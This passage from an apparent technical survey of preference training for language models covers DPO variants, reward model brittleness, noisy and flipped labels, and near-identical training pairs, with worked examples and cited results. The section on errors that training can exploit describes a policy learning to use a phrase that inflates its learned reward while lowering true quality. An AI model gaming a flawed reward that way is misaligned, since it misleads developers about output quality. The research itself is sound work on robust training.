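with α = 10. The first term fits the known score and the second penalises any difference between the two versions. This is a way of making the learned reward smoother, with paraphrases defined as close together. The table gives accuracy on the original pairs, then on the edited ones.

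| Category | Standard training | With the paraphrase penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Difficult conversation | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

With the penalty, editing the difficult conversations lowered accuracy by 8.7 points instead of 16.6. The penalty helped with edits quite unlike paraphrasing, which is a stronger result than if it had helped only with paraphrases. But the penalised model was less accurate on the original pairs in every category, and on the edited safety pairs too.

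The steadier scores also led to better outputs. Wu and colleagues used each reward model to pick the best of 64 answers, and also to pick answers for further training. The penalised model's choices won up to 59% of comparisons with the standard model's. The judge was Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which had also written the paraphrases, so comparisons by human judges would be stronger evidence.

The penalty can do harm when a paraphrase changes the meaning. Suppose a rewording drops the word "not" and the true scores of the two versions differ by 3. If the reward model could set both scores freely and had a label for each, minimising the squared errors plus the penalty would shrink the gap to 3/(1 + 2α), or 0.14 at α = 10, so advice and its opposite would get nearly the same score.

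### Sharp rewards and brittle reward models

The dropped "not" and the lookalike letters are both small edits, but a reward model's score should change a lot for the first and stay about the same for the second. A true reward is sharp if a small edit really changes the quality of the output, while a learned reward is brittle if its score changes when the quality hasn't. A reward model can also be too smooth, for example if it gives the same score to answers that recommend 10 mg and 100 mg of a drug. A measured Lipschitz ratio doesn't distinguish these cases, because it measures how much the score changed and not how much it should have changed.

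*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents Crome, a method for training a reward model to avoid both errors. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites an answer so that one of them gets better or worse. Training on these pairs teaches the reward model to change its score when such a quality changes. To teach it to keep its score the same when answers differ but neither is better, Crome also pairs two answers with an unrelated question, so that neither is useful, and labels them a tie. The loss on a tie is the fractional-label loss described earlier with a target gap of zero, so it is lowest when the reward model scores both answers equally.

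Crome raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 81.2% to 87.8%, and accuracy on safety from 77.5% to 87.1%, for a 9-billion-parameter model that compares two answers directly. RRM, an earlier method of adding training pairs, averaged 82.5%. Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt reWordBench, which was not yet public, and found that Crome lost 19.8% of its accuracy under the edits, compared with 21.5% for RRM. That difference is small, so much of Crome's advantage over RRM on edited text comes from its higher accuracy before the edits.

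Training on the quality-changing pairs without ties gave worse results than every version that included ties. The reward model therefore seems to need separate examples to learn to respond to real differences and to ignore superficial ones. But both kinds of example depend on which differences the language model writing them treats as real, and the reward model can learn that model's mistakes.

### Why one wrong token is difficult to train on

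In many fields, even a perfect reward model would have to give very different scores to nearly identical outputs. One wrong digit can invalidate a proof, and replacing "<" with "<=" can make a program read past the end of a list. A missing "not" reverses medical advice. In sickle cell disease, the protein beta-globin differs from the usual form at one of its 146 amino acids.

Pairs that differ only by such an edit have two advantages as training data. First, the reward gap is large, so the label is reliable, and a test or a calculator can often supply that label. Second, when only one token differs, that token must explain the label. Two independently written solutions of 200 tokens may differ almost everywhere, so a label on them doesn't show which difference mattered.

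The difficulty is in the update. The two outputs are nearly the same to the model, and the overlap between their gradients helps to meet the condition for displacement described earlier. To see how this happens within a text, divide the chosen output into a shared beginning p, a correct token a and a shared ending s. The rejected output has a wrong token b in place of a. The log-probability of the beginning cancels, so the implicit margin depends on

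$$\log\frac{\pi(a\mid p)}{\pi(b\mid p)} + \log\frac{\pi(s\mid p,a)}{\pi(s\mid p,b)},$$

minus the same expression for the reference model. The first term does what one would hope, since it makes the correct token more likely at the point of the error. The second rewards the model for finding the same ending more plausible after the correct token than after the wrong one. The loss doesn't hold the probability of the beginning in place at all.

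In an invented example, the correct token has a probability of 0.90 and the wrong one 0.05. The same 200-token ending follows either token. Each token in the ending has a probability of 0.95 after the correct token and 0.90 after the wrong one, because the ending's author wrote it to follow the correct one. The two contexts are so similar that training can shift each later token's score only by the same amount in both texts.

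For each later token, the chosen output raises the score by 1 − 0.95 = 0.05 and the rejected output lowers it by 1 − 0.90 = 0.10, so the score falls by 0.05. The table gives the resulting first-order changes in log-probability, up to a common factor.

| Part of the output | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Shared beginning | 0 | 0 |
| Edited token | +0.15 | −1.85 |
| 200 tokens after it | −0.50 | −1.00 |
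| Total | −0.35 | −2.85 |

The margin grows by 2.50, and the model becomes more likely to write the correct token where the error was. The chosen output as a whole still becomes less likely, because the model is now less likely to write the good ending that follows. Each token after the edit lowers the chosen output's log-probability by only 0.0025, so the output would have become more likely if fewer than 60 tokens had followed the edit. Comparing only the faulty passage could therefore avoid the problem.

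### What happened in mathematics

Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues drew attention to near-identical pairs in *Smaug* (2024), one of the early accounts of likelihood displacement. Their remedy, DPO-Positive or DPOP, subtracts a penalty from the margin when the chosen output falls below its starting probability:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}-\lambda\max\!\Big(0,\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi(y_w)}\Big)\right]\right)$$

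In the first numerical example of displacement, the chosen output's probability halved while the DPO loss at β = 1 fell from 0.69 to 0.18. With λ = 5, the DPOP penalty is 3.47, which is larger than the log-ratio margin of 1.61. The DPOP loss therefore rises to 2.00, and training with it pushes to reverse the change.

#### Whole solutions

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) used a simpler remedy in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*. They had Llama-2-70B-Chat write 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. They paired solutions that reached the right answer with solutions that didn't, and trained on up to 60,000 pairs. To the DPO loss they added the negative log-probability per token of the chosen solution, a term that falls as that solution becomes more likely. The table gives accuracy on the test problems.

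| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| DPO | 61.8% |
| DPO after imitating the chosen solutions | 60.3% |
| Imitating the chosen solutions only | 65.2% |
| DPO with the likelihood term | 73.1% |

DPO used the same pairs with and without the likelihood term, so the 11.3-point gain comes from the changed loss. The log-probability of the chosen solutions rose during training with the term and fell without it, although the margin grew in both cases. Repeating the procedure with new solutions from the updated model brought accuracy to 81.6% after four rounds.

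Plain DPO still increased reward, improving accuracy by 6.2 points, even though the chosen solutions became less likely. The gain was much larger with the likelihood term.

Imitation alone has the opposite weakness, because it also makes rejected outputs more likely. When Pang and colleagues trained only on the chosen solutions, the probability of the rejected ones rose too and stayed close to that of the chosen ones. A model that learns to write correct solutions also becomes more likely to write wrong ones that look like them. This would do little damage if the reward were smooth, but a wrong answer to an arithmetic problem earns no reward for resembling the right one. Rejected outputs are needed in training to separate the two, and the likelihood term limits the side effects of making them less likely.

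The reward in these experiments is sharp, but the paired solutions are not small edits of each other, because the model wrote each one separately. The experiments help explain why Won and colleagues found that keeping the probability of chosen outputs high helped on knowledge questions but not on open-ended requests. A request for a story has many good answers, so if the chosen one becomes less likely, another good one may well become more likely. In arithmetic, changing a correct solution is more likely to make it wrong.

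#### Single steps with an error added

In *Subtle Errors in Reasoning*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024) deliberately made pairs of nearly identical outputs. They had found that about 75% of Qwen2-7B's errors were slips within a step, such as a miscalculation, a wrong substitution or a missing term. Their method, RISE, turns such slips into training data.

1. The model writes five solutions to a problem, and the method keeps one correct and one incorrect solution as an ordinary pair.
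2. The same model then receives each step of the correct solution, with an instruction to introduce an error by replacing, swapping or deleting something. About ten tokens change.
3. A filter drops edited steps that differ too much from the original, measured by edit distance.
4. Training uses the ordinary pair together with one edited step per problem for Qwen2 models, or three for Llama 3.1 models.

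For an edited step, DPO compares only the correct and faulty versions of that step, given the problem and the steps before it. A likelihood term applies only when the chosen text becomes less likely than under the reference model. Unlike the penalty in DPOP, this term is outside the sigmoid, so its gradient doesn't shrink as the margin grows.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH (competition problems) |
|---|---|---|
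| Qwen2-7B | 85.4% → 88.4% | 52.2% → 59.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.0% → 87.9% | 48.3% → 51.0% |
| Qwen2-72B | 93.1% → 94.0% | 68.8% → 69.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.9% → 95.2% | 65.0% → 66.4% |

Step-DPO, an earlier method that also compares single steps but relies on GPT-4 to help annotate them, scored 88.5% on the easier problems and 55.8% on the harder ones with Qwen2-7B. RISE matched the first score and beat the second by 4.1 points without the annotations. RISE did not improve results on the hardest test, 30 olympiad-style problems of which the two largest models solved four and seven both before and after. Xu and colleagues explain that the models fail such problems for reasons other than slips.

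The scores in the table reflect the combined effect of the edited steps, the ordinary pairs and the likelihood term. They show that training can succeed with near-identical pairs included, but not how much those pairs contributed. Xu and colleagues also assume that the model nearly always introduces a real error, reasoning that almost any change to a number or symbol breaks a calculation.

#### What reconciles the results

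Training on near-identical pairs caused problems in *Smaug* but produced better models in RISE. The most obvious reason is RISE's likelihood term, which Xu and colleagues included because they expected such pairs to make correct solutions less likely. RISE also leaves the later steps out of the comparison, which may help because the damage in the invented example came from the 200 tokens after the edit. The ordinary pairs may help too, since their solutions differ in more than a few tokens. No experiment described here tests these explanations separately, so we don't know how much each one matters.

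The same reasoning may explain why Razin and colleagues found edit distance a poor predictor of displacement. Edit distance doesn't depend on where the changes are. An error in the first line of a proof has the same edit distance as one in the last line, but the early error leaves hundreds of tokens whose probability the loss can lower, and the late one leaves almost none.

### Designing sequences under strict rules

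In some design problems, the reward changes sharply nearly everywhere. A protein is a chain of amino acids, each written as a letter, and many single-letter changes stop it from folding or working. Laboratory tests are slow, so researchers also use artificial problems with a similar structure and an exact score, such as Ehrlich functions.

An Ehrlich function rules out any sequence that contains a forbidden pair of adjacent letters. It scores the remaining sequences by how much of each of several motifs they contain, where a motif is a short pattern of letters at fixed spacings. For each motif, the function takes the largest fraction found in the sequence and rounds it down to one of a few levels. The score is the product of these rounded fractions.

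Suppose there are two motifs of four letters each, and the completed fraction of each motif is rounded down to 0, 0.5 or 1. A sequence with both motifs complete scores 1. Changing one letter of the first motif leaves three quarters of it, which rounds down and lowers the score to 0.5. Changing a second letter of the same motif makes no difference. Changing a third reduces the score to 0, although the second motif is still complete. Two sequences that differ by one letter can therefore have the same reward or very different rewards.

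In such a problem, the result depends heavily on which sequences receive the displaced probability. Suppose the sequence has 32 letters, 8 of which belong to motifs, and 10% of neighbouring pairs are forbidden. A random change to one letter misses the motifs 75% of the time and creates no forbidden pair about 81% of the time, so it preserves a perfect score about 61% of the time. Five random changes preserve it only about 8% of the time. A language model that moves probability from a good sequence to loose variations on it will therefore mostly produce bad sequences.

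Chen, Stanton and colleagues tested language models on Ehrlich functions in *Generalists vs. Specialists* (2024). Under DPO, both the chosen and the rejected sequences became less likely, and the trained models reached lower rewards than models trained by imitation or with MargE (margin-aligned expectation), a loss that uses the reward values themselves. This is the clearest case here of displacement accompanying a worse result. DPO uses only the order of the two sequences, so MargE differs from it in both the loss and the information available, and the comparison between them doesn't show that displacement alone caused the difference. The comparison with imitation is stronger evidence, because imitation doesn't use the size of the reward gap either.

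DPO has nevertheless worked on real proteins. In *Aligning Protein Generative Models with Experimental Fitness via Direct Preference Optimization*, Widatalla, Rafailov and Hie (2024) used laboratory measurements to train a model to prefer stabilising variants of a protein to destabilising ones. Their model predicted stability better than both the original model and a version fine-tuned without preferences. This is mainly evidence for the margin and ranking claims, because predicting stability requires ranking variants correctly, which a model can do even if all of them have become less likely.

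In *Improving Protein Sequence Design through Designability Preference Optimization*, Xue, Kubaney and colleagues (2025) trained a model that writes protein sequences, using preferences from AlphaFold, a program that predicts a protein's structure and reports its confidence in each part. They replaced the single preference between whole sequences with a separate signal for each amino acid, so that training could correct the weak parts of a design and leave the good parts alone. Like RISE, the method directs training to the part of the sequence where the difference lies. On a set of enzyme design problems, the share of designs that passed computer checks nearly tripled. But the checks also rely on predicted structures, so the result doesn't show that nearly three times as many designs would work in a laboratory.

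## What do noisy rewards and labels do?

The labels and scores used in training can be wrong, whether or not the true reward is smooth. Three kinds of error have different effects. Random label flips happen when a rater misreads a reply or clicks the wrong button, regardless of which output is better. Random score errors make a reward model rate some outputs too high and others too low, with no pattern. Systematic errors follow a pattern that training can exploit, such as a preference for long replies whatever they contain. More data reduces the effect of random errors but reinforces systematic ones.

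### Random flips shrink the reward gap

Suppose one output's true reward is 1 higher than another's, so raters prefer it 73.1% of the time, and a recording error then reverses 20% of the labels at random. The share of labels favouring the better output falls to 0.8 × 0.731 + 0.2 × 0.269 = 0.639. The Bradley–Terry model converts this into a gap of log(0.639/0.361), or about 0.57. For a true preference rate p and a flip rate ε, the observed rate p̃ satisfies

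$$\tilde p - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)\,(p-\tfrac12).$$

As long as ε is below 50%, the better output still gets most of the labels. Unlimited labels therefore still give the right order, but the gap they give is too small.

| True reward gap | Recovered gap, 10% flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 1.83 | 1.22 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 2.14 | 1.36 | 0.40 |

Large gaps shrink the most, because no recovered gap can exceed log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 1.39 when 20% of labels are flipped. The recovered gaps between A and B and between B and C then no longer sum to the gap between A and C, so DPO can fit them only approximately, as happens when raters don't follow the logistic curve.

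In the earlier example, outputs A, B and C had rewards of 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, pairs compared equally often and 20% of labels flipped, the ideal policy's average reward is 1.04, compared with 1.35 with clean labels and 0.70 for the reference model. B's probability rises from 0.300 to 0.321, whereas with clean labels it falls to 0.292. The flips shrink C's advantage, so less probability shifts from B to C. An output's probability can therefore rise because the labels are noisier.

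Flipped labels also increase the number of labels needed. At a true reward gap of 1, finding the right order with 95% confidence takes about 10 clean labels, about 33 if 20% are flipped, and about 310 if 40% are flipped. If a pair's only label is wrong, DPO widens the margin in the wrong direction unless other pairs correct it.

### Correcting for a known flip rate

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, change the loss so that random flips cancel out on average. Let ℒ(a, b) be the DPO loss with a as the chosen output and b as the rejected one. Their method, rDPO, minimises

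$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w,y_l)-\varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y_l,y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

An earlier method, conservative DPO or cDPO, adds the second term instead of subtracting it and doesn't divide by 1 − 2ε. When the true gap is 1 and 20% of labels are flipped, rDPO recovers a gap of 1, DPO 0.57 and cDPO 0.34. The cDPO gap is smallest because the method softens labels that the flips have already softened.

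rDPO's noise correction gives each label more influence. It adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to DPO's gradient weight, σ(−m), where m is the margin, while cDPO subtracts ε from that weight. At a 40% flip rate, the weights at the start of training are 2.5 for rDPO, 0.5 for DPO and 0.1 for cDPO. The rDPO weight never drops below 2, so a single label keeps increasing the margin at nearly full strength even if the label is wrong. cDPO stops increasing the margin at 0.41.

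Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, for a simple class of policies and with good coverage, rDPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data as DPO needs with clean labels, where ε is the fraction of labels that are flipped. The factor is 2.8 when 20% of labels are flipped and 25 when 40% are. The proof assumes the developer knows ε, but in practice developers tune it.

They tested the method on film reviews written by GPT-2 Large, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They trained on 10,000 pairs after flipping 40% of the labels. The table shows the average true reward of the trained models' reviews. The PPO variants apply the same corrections to the reward model's loss.

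| Training | Clean labels | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| cDPO | not reported | 0.83 |
| rDPO | not reported | 0.99 |
| PPO | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| PPO, conservative loss | not reported | 0.87 |
| PPO, corrected loss | not reported | 0.94 |

This is direct evidence about the reward claim, though the task was easy and the experimenters chose the flip rate. DPO was also somewhat less stable than its final score suggests, with an average reward of 0.93 after 200 steps and 0.72 after 400. cDPO did worse than DPO, as the calculation above would suggest, but the same conservative loss helped PPO.

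On Anthropic's public dialogue dataset, whose flip rate is unknown, they tried values from 10% to 40% and got the best results at 10%. With Llama 2 7B, rDPO improved the win rate over the SFT model by 51%, compared with 46% for DPO and 39% for cDPO. Yet Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, cite estimates that more than 25% of this dataset's labels are noisy. Much of that noise may be disagreement about close pairs, which rDPO doesn't correct.

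### When similar examples outvote the flips

A model can also resist flips without any correction if it generalises from many similar examples. Im and Li extend their earlier analysis of clustered prompts and one-token answers to noisy labels, now with two clusters, one for each correct answer. With N examples, the share of new prompts on which the margin has the wrong sign stays close to zero as long as

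$$\varepsilon \le \tfrac12 - C\,\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}},$$

where C is a constant and γ measures how tightly each cluster is concentrated. How close to zero depends strongly on γ. In 512 dimensions, the main factor in the bound is about 10⁻¹⁵ at γ = 1 but 0.47 at γ = 1/8. The result also requires clusters that are far enough apart, and it covers DPO and several related losses.

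The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on yes-or-no statements about personality traits, with between 0 and 50% of the labels flipped. For one trait, the average embeddings of the two kinds of statement were 18.3 apart, and accuracy held up well as more labels were flipped. For another, they were only 5.1 apart, and accuracy soon began to fall almost linearly. The instruction-tuned version of the model separated the statements more widely, and its accuracy held up better. A smaller model did worse on both. The method can be used without knowing the flip rate, but judging whether a dataset is safe requires estimating that rate and examining the embeddings.

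Im and Li also study noise that most affects pairs with similar rewards. They divide every true reward gap by a number ω before applying the sigmoid. With ω = 2, raters prefer the better output 62% of the time at a gap of 1 and 92% at a gap of 5. Every gap shrinks by the same factor, so under ideal conditions dividing β by ω would restore the intended policy. Rescaling β can't correct for random flips in the same way, because they distort large gaps more than small ones.

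Luo and colleagues tested ambiguity another way, by replacing the preference rates of 10% to 80% of comparisons with random values between 40% and 60%. The regret of the learned reward model rose as they changed more comparisons. The new labels are coin tosses on average, so making 80% of comparisons ambiguous removes about as much signal as flipping 40% of labels.

### How noise differs from sharpness

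The earlier dosage instructions, "Take 10 mg" and "Take 100 mg", have a true reward gap of 3 and an embedding distance of 0.05. If 20% of the labels are flipped at random, the gap implied by the labels shrinks to 1.22. With enough labels on this pair, we could estimate that figure precisely and, if we knew the flip rate, work out the true gap. If the labels are clean but the reward model is Lipschitz with L = 10, it can't give the two instructions a gap above 0.5, however many labels it is trained on. It therefore predicts that raters will prefer the higher-reward instruction at most 62% of the time, when they actually do so 95% of the time.

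Flipped labels can also make a sharp reward look smoother than it is. The smallest L that fits this pair is 60, but estimating it from the noisy labels gives about 24.

With one label per pair, noise can only average out across different pairs, which works if similar pairs deserve the same label. Suppose that in 90 of 100 similar pairs, raters choose the more detailed reply, and in the other 10 they choose the shorter one because the extra detail is wrong. A model that can't represent whether the extra detail is correct can't distinguish those 10 labels from a 10% flip rate, and correcting for flips would treat them as mistakes. Having new raters label the 10 pairs would show which explanation is right. They would mostly choose the detailed reply if the original labels were flips, and the shorter one if the exceptions were real.

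### Chance labels on rarely compared outputs

Labels can mislead even if nobody makes a recording error. Bradley–Terry raters sometimes prefer the worse output, and if that output appears in only one comparison, no other label can offset the misleading one. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, construct an example with three outputs, rewards between 0 and 1, and a bad output that is rarely compared. DPO has at least a 9.9% chance of ending with an average reward more than 0.15 below the best available policy's, whatever β is. In a second example, training starts from the best available policy and a good output is rarely compared. DPO then has at least a 9.9% chance of lowering the average reward by more than 0.1.

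Their remedy for the first case, POWER, uses length-normalised log-probabilities and adds a term that keeps chosen outputs likely. It doesn't solve the second case, for which they propose dynamic labels. A label starts at l = 1 and drifts towards the preference probability that the model currently gives. For a pair with a single label, if d is the difference between the model's scores for the two outputs, the dynamics are

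$$\dot d = \alpha\mu\,\big(l-\sigma(d)\big), \qquad \dot l = -\gamma\,\big(l-\sigma(d)\big).$$

Here α is the learning rate, μ is the share of the data that compares these two outputs, and γ now sets how fast the label drifts. Since γd + αμl stays constant, a model that starts at d = 0 stops where

$$d = \frac{\alpha\mu}{\gamma}\,\sigma(-d).$$

The model moves to d = 0.005 when αμ/γ is 0.01, to d = 0.40 when it is 1, and to d = 3.36 when it is 100. So a rare comparison barely changes the model, and even a unanimous label has a finite effect.

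In most language datasets, however, μ is the same for nearly every pair, so it can't separate reliable labels from unreliable ones. The labels that fade are probably those that the rest of the data doesn't support. This protects a good model from stray labels but may also preserve its existing mistakes.

The combined method doesn't need a flip rate, but developers must tune γ and the strength of the likelihood term. Rashidinejad and Tian report gains over DPO of up to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 11.5 on Arena-Hard with Llama 3 8B models. These comparisons used datasets without added flips, so they don't show how much of the gain came from handling noise. In the same tests, cDPO beat DPO by 0.5 to 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 in three settings and scored 1.5 points lower in the fourth.

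Noise can also enter through the reference model. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which the preference data stayed clean but the SFT data included film reviews generated by an untuned GPT-2 Large. This lowered the reward DPO achieved at a given KL divergence, but the difference disappeared above a divergence of about 10.

### Holding back when labels are uncertain

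In *LatentCP-DPO*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) use held-out labels to estimate uncertainty. They train a pilot policy with DPO, then record the probability it gives to each actual label in a separate calibration set. From these probabilities they choose a cutoff that most labels pass. For a new pair without a label, they check which of the two possible labels would pass. If the new pairs come from the same source as the calibration pairs, this technique, called conformal prediction, guarantees that the actual label passes with probability at least 1 − γ, where γ is now a chosen error rate.

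If only one label passes, the final policy maximises

$$\log\sigma(m) - \frac{\gamma}{\alpha}\max(m,0),$$

where m is the margin in favour of that label and α is a second error rate, for statements about the reward gap. With γ = 0.02 and α = 0.2, the best margin is 2.2, whereas ordinary DPO would push it up without limit. If both labels pass, the best margin is zero. The method is pessimistic in the sense that it prepares for the least favourable reward gap that the calibration data allow.

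It requires labelled calibration data and a correct preference model, but not a flip rate. Random flips make the preference model incorrect, because the labels no longer follow the Bradley–Terry probabilities for the true reward. Liu and colleagues also prove that the bias from this caution can persist no matter how many unlabelled pairs they add.

The measured benefit is small. Qwen3-8B trained on rankings of six replies ordered pairs correctly 66.6% of the time, compared with 66.5% for DPO. The sets of plausible rankings were 2.78% smaller at the same target coverage, but that measures the precision of the predictions, not the quality of the model's replies. The experiment used γ = 0.20 and α = 0.30. With pairwise labels, these values would make the best margin zero even when only one label passes.

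### Errors in reward scores

When a reward model supplies the labels, its errors mostly affect pairs whose true rewards are close. If each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5, the error in the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of 0.71. The reward model then gets the order wrong about 24% of the time at a true gap of 0.5, 8% at a gap of 1 and 0.2% at a gap of 2. Scoring the same outputs again with the same model reproduces the same errors, so averaging them out requires other reward models or human raters with independent errors.

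Developers often score several outputs and train on the highest and the lowest. This favors pairs with a large true gap, but also pairs in which scoring errors raised the top score and lowered the bottom one. Suppose the true rewards of ten outputs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The gap between the highest and lowest scores then averages 3.44, and the true gap between those two outputs averages 2.75. If the outputs are nearly equal in quality, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the score gap still averages 1.66, but the true gap averages only 0.23. A rule that keeps pairs with large learned gaps could easily keep such a pair, even though its outputs differ little in quality.

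With normally distributed score errors, the gap in true reward between the highest- and lowest-scoring outputs still grows as one samples more outputs. But *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) reports that training on these two outputs doesn't reliably improve as the number of samples increases. Win rates fluctuated for a base Llama model and fell for an instruction-tuned one. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, they rose slightly and then fell. Score errors may be responsible, but the cause may also be rejected outputs that the model would hardly ever write, which the squeezing account predicts are harmful.

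In *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) had a model write ten programs for each of 164 problems and compared the programs' reward scores with their actual correctness. The scores were more reliable at the top and bottom of the scale than in the middle, so the researchers changed PPO to sample several outputs per prompt and train on only some of them. In the table, R² is the share of variation in average correctness that the reward explains, after grouping programs with similar scores.

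| Outputs used for training | R² | Solved, HumanEval | Solved, LeetCode contests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.886 | 80.2% | 29.8% |
| Highest-scoring only | 0.454 | 75.8% | 16.8% |
| Highest-scoring and a random other | 0.922 | 82.9% | 33.0% |
| Highest- and lowest-scoring | 0.952 | 82.4% | 30.4% |

Zhang and colleagues suggest using R² to choose a filter before training, which requires knowing the actual correctness of a sample of outputs. But R² tends to rise when the scores are further apart, even if the errors are just as large, so it doesn't measure reliability alone. The filter also helped when the reward only checked the final answer to a mathematics problem, raising accuracy from 82.1% to 83.8% on one benchmark. Such a reward has little noise, so part of the benefit must come from something other than filtering out noise.

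### Errors that training can exploit

Systematic errors can reverse a preference at flip rates where random errors would preserve it. Suppose the better of two replies has a reward 1 higher but is shorter, and 40% of the raters who would have chosen it pick the longer reply instead. The better reply's share of the labels falls from 73.1% to 43.9%, and the reward gap recovered from those labels is −0.25. Only 29% of the labels have changed, whereas flipping 40% at random would have preserved the order. Collecting more labels from the same raters would make the wrong order look more certain. The rDPO correction wouldn't help either, because it assumes that flips don't depend on what the outputs contain.

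A brittle reward model can have the same effect through its scores. Suppose 1% of the reference model's outputs contain a phrase that makes their learned reward 4 higher than the rest, although their true reward is 1 lower. The policy that maximises learned reward minus the KL penalty uses the phrase in 36% of its outputs at β = 1 and in 97% at β = 0.5. In both cases, its average true reward is lower than the reference model's, even though its average learned reward is higher.

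Sampling more outputs for each pair makes this error more common in the training data. The chance that at least one output contains the phrase rises from about 5% with five outputs to about 63% with a hundred. If one does, and the learned rewards of the other outputs are close together, an output with the phrase becomes the chosen one.

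## Which changes to the data or the loss help?

Correcting for flipped labels, as rDPO does, doesn't fix other failures. Even with perfect labels, DPO can make chosen outputs less likely, and its loss doesn't limit how likely outputs that nobody compared can become. Pairs of very similar outputs also cause problems. Developers can address these problems by changing the loss, the penalty or the data, but fixing them doesn't always improve the model's answers.

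### Adding a supervised term

The simplest way to keep a chosen output likely is to go on imitating it during preference training:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \lambda \log \pi(y_w \mid x).$$

Pang and colleagues gained 11.3 points on school mathematics with a per-token version of this term. The effect depends on the weight λ, as the earlier two-parameter example shows. In that example, the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected outputs have gradients (1, 0) and (1.5, 1), and DPO alone lowers both. The table gives their first-order changes for a unit step at β = 0.1 and a margin of zero.

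| λ | Chosen output | Rejected output | Log-ratio margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.025 | −0.088 | +0.063 |
| 0.04 | +0.015 | −0.028 | +0.043 |
| 0.10 | +0.075 | +0.063 | +0.013 |
| 0.20 | +0.175 | +0.213 | −0.038 |

When the supervised term has weight λ = 0.04, the chosen output gains probability and the rejected one loses it. At λ = 0.10, both gain, because supervised training on the chosen output also makes the rejected one more likely. At λ = 0.20, the rejected output gains more and the margin shrinks. The same λ must work for pairs with very different gradients. The balance between the two loss terms also shifts during training, because DPO's weight on a pair shrinks as its margin grows, while the supervised term's weight stays fixed.

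### Weakening the push against the rejected output

*DPO-Shift* multiplies the rejected output's implicit reward by a factor s between 0 and 1:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - s\,\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

A small step now goes along g_w − s g_l, where g_w and g_l are the two gradients. Compared with a DPO step of the same size, it adds

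$$(1-s)\,\langle g_w,g_l\rangle \quad\text{and}\quad (1-s)\big(\langle g_w,g_l\rangle-\|g_l\|^2\big)$$

to the changes in the chosen output's log-probability and in the margin. If the inner product is positive but smaller than the squared length of g_l, the chosen output does better than under DPO and the margin does worse. The paper proves a trade-off of this form, using a smoothed share of correctly separated pairs in place of the margin. On the UltraFeedback test set, with Llama 3 8B after SFT, the inner product was positive for 71.4% of pairs, and the quantity that governs the margin was negative for 81.7%.

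The theorem covers a single step, and its formula is exact only while both losses give the pair the same weight, as they do at the start of training. The theorem also compares the result with DPO, not with the reference model. In the two-parameter example, s = 0.95 changes the chosen output's log-probability by −0.43 instead of −0.50, so the output still becomes less likely. It becomes more likely only when s is below two thirds, and at s = 0.6 the margin grows by 0.55 instead of 1.25.

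The table shows scores on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions on which a judge model rates answers from 1 to 10.

| Factor s | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 5.64 | 5.88 |
| 1 (DPO) | 6.51 | 6.88 |
| 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| 0.75 | 6.44 | 6.70 |
| 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |

Lower factors made the chosen outputs more likely, but the lowest factor gave the worst answers of any DPO variant in the table. Of ten fixed factors, three beat DPO with Llama and none did with Qwen. Some schedules that changed the factor during training did better, scoring up to 7.04 with Qwen, but picking the best of many settings after seeing the scores is a weak test.

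At s = 0.95, the perplexity of the chosen test outputs was 4.5, compared with 19.0 under DPO. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability per token, so a typical token in those outputs was about four times as likely as under DPO. MT-Bench scores at that factor were no higher than DPO's. In a separate comparison, DPO-Shift with factors near 1 consistently beat DPO, but the judging criteria included closeness to a reference answer from the dataset, which favours a method that keeps chosen outputs likely.

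The method produces a smaller margin. In theory, its optimum is also generally no longer the ideal RLHF policy when raters disagree about a pair, because raising both outputs' probabilities lowers this loss for either label. Factors above 1 are risky, and Llama soon produced unreadable text at 1.05.

### Changing the penalty

The KL penalty belongs to a family of measures called f-divergences. If t(y) is the ratio of an output's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model, an f-divergence is

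$$D_f(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, f\big(t(y)\big).$$

The function f is the generator, and for KL it is t log t. Other generators lead to a similar loss, with the slope of f in place of the logarithm:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta f'(t_w)-\beta f'(t_l)\big).$$

For KL the slope is log t + 1. The ones cancel, which gives back DPO.

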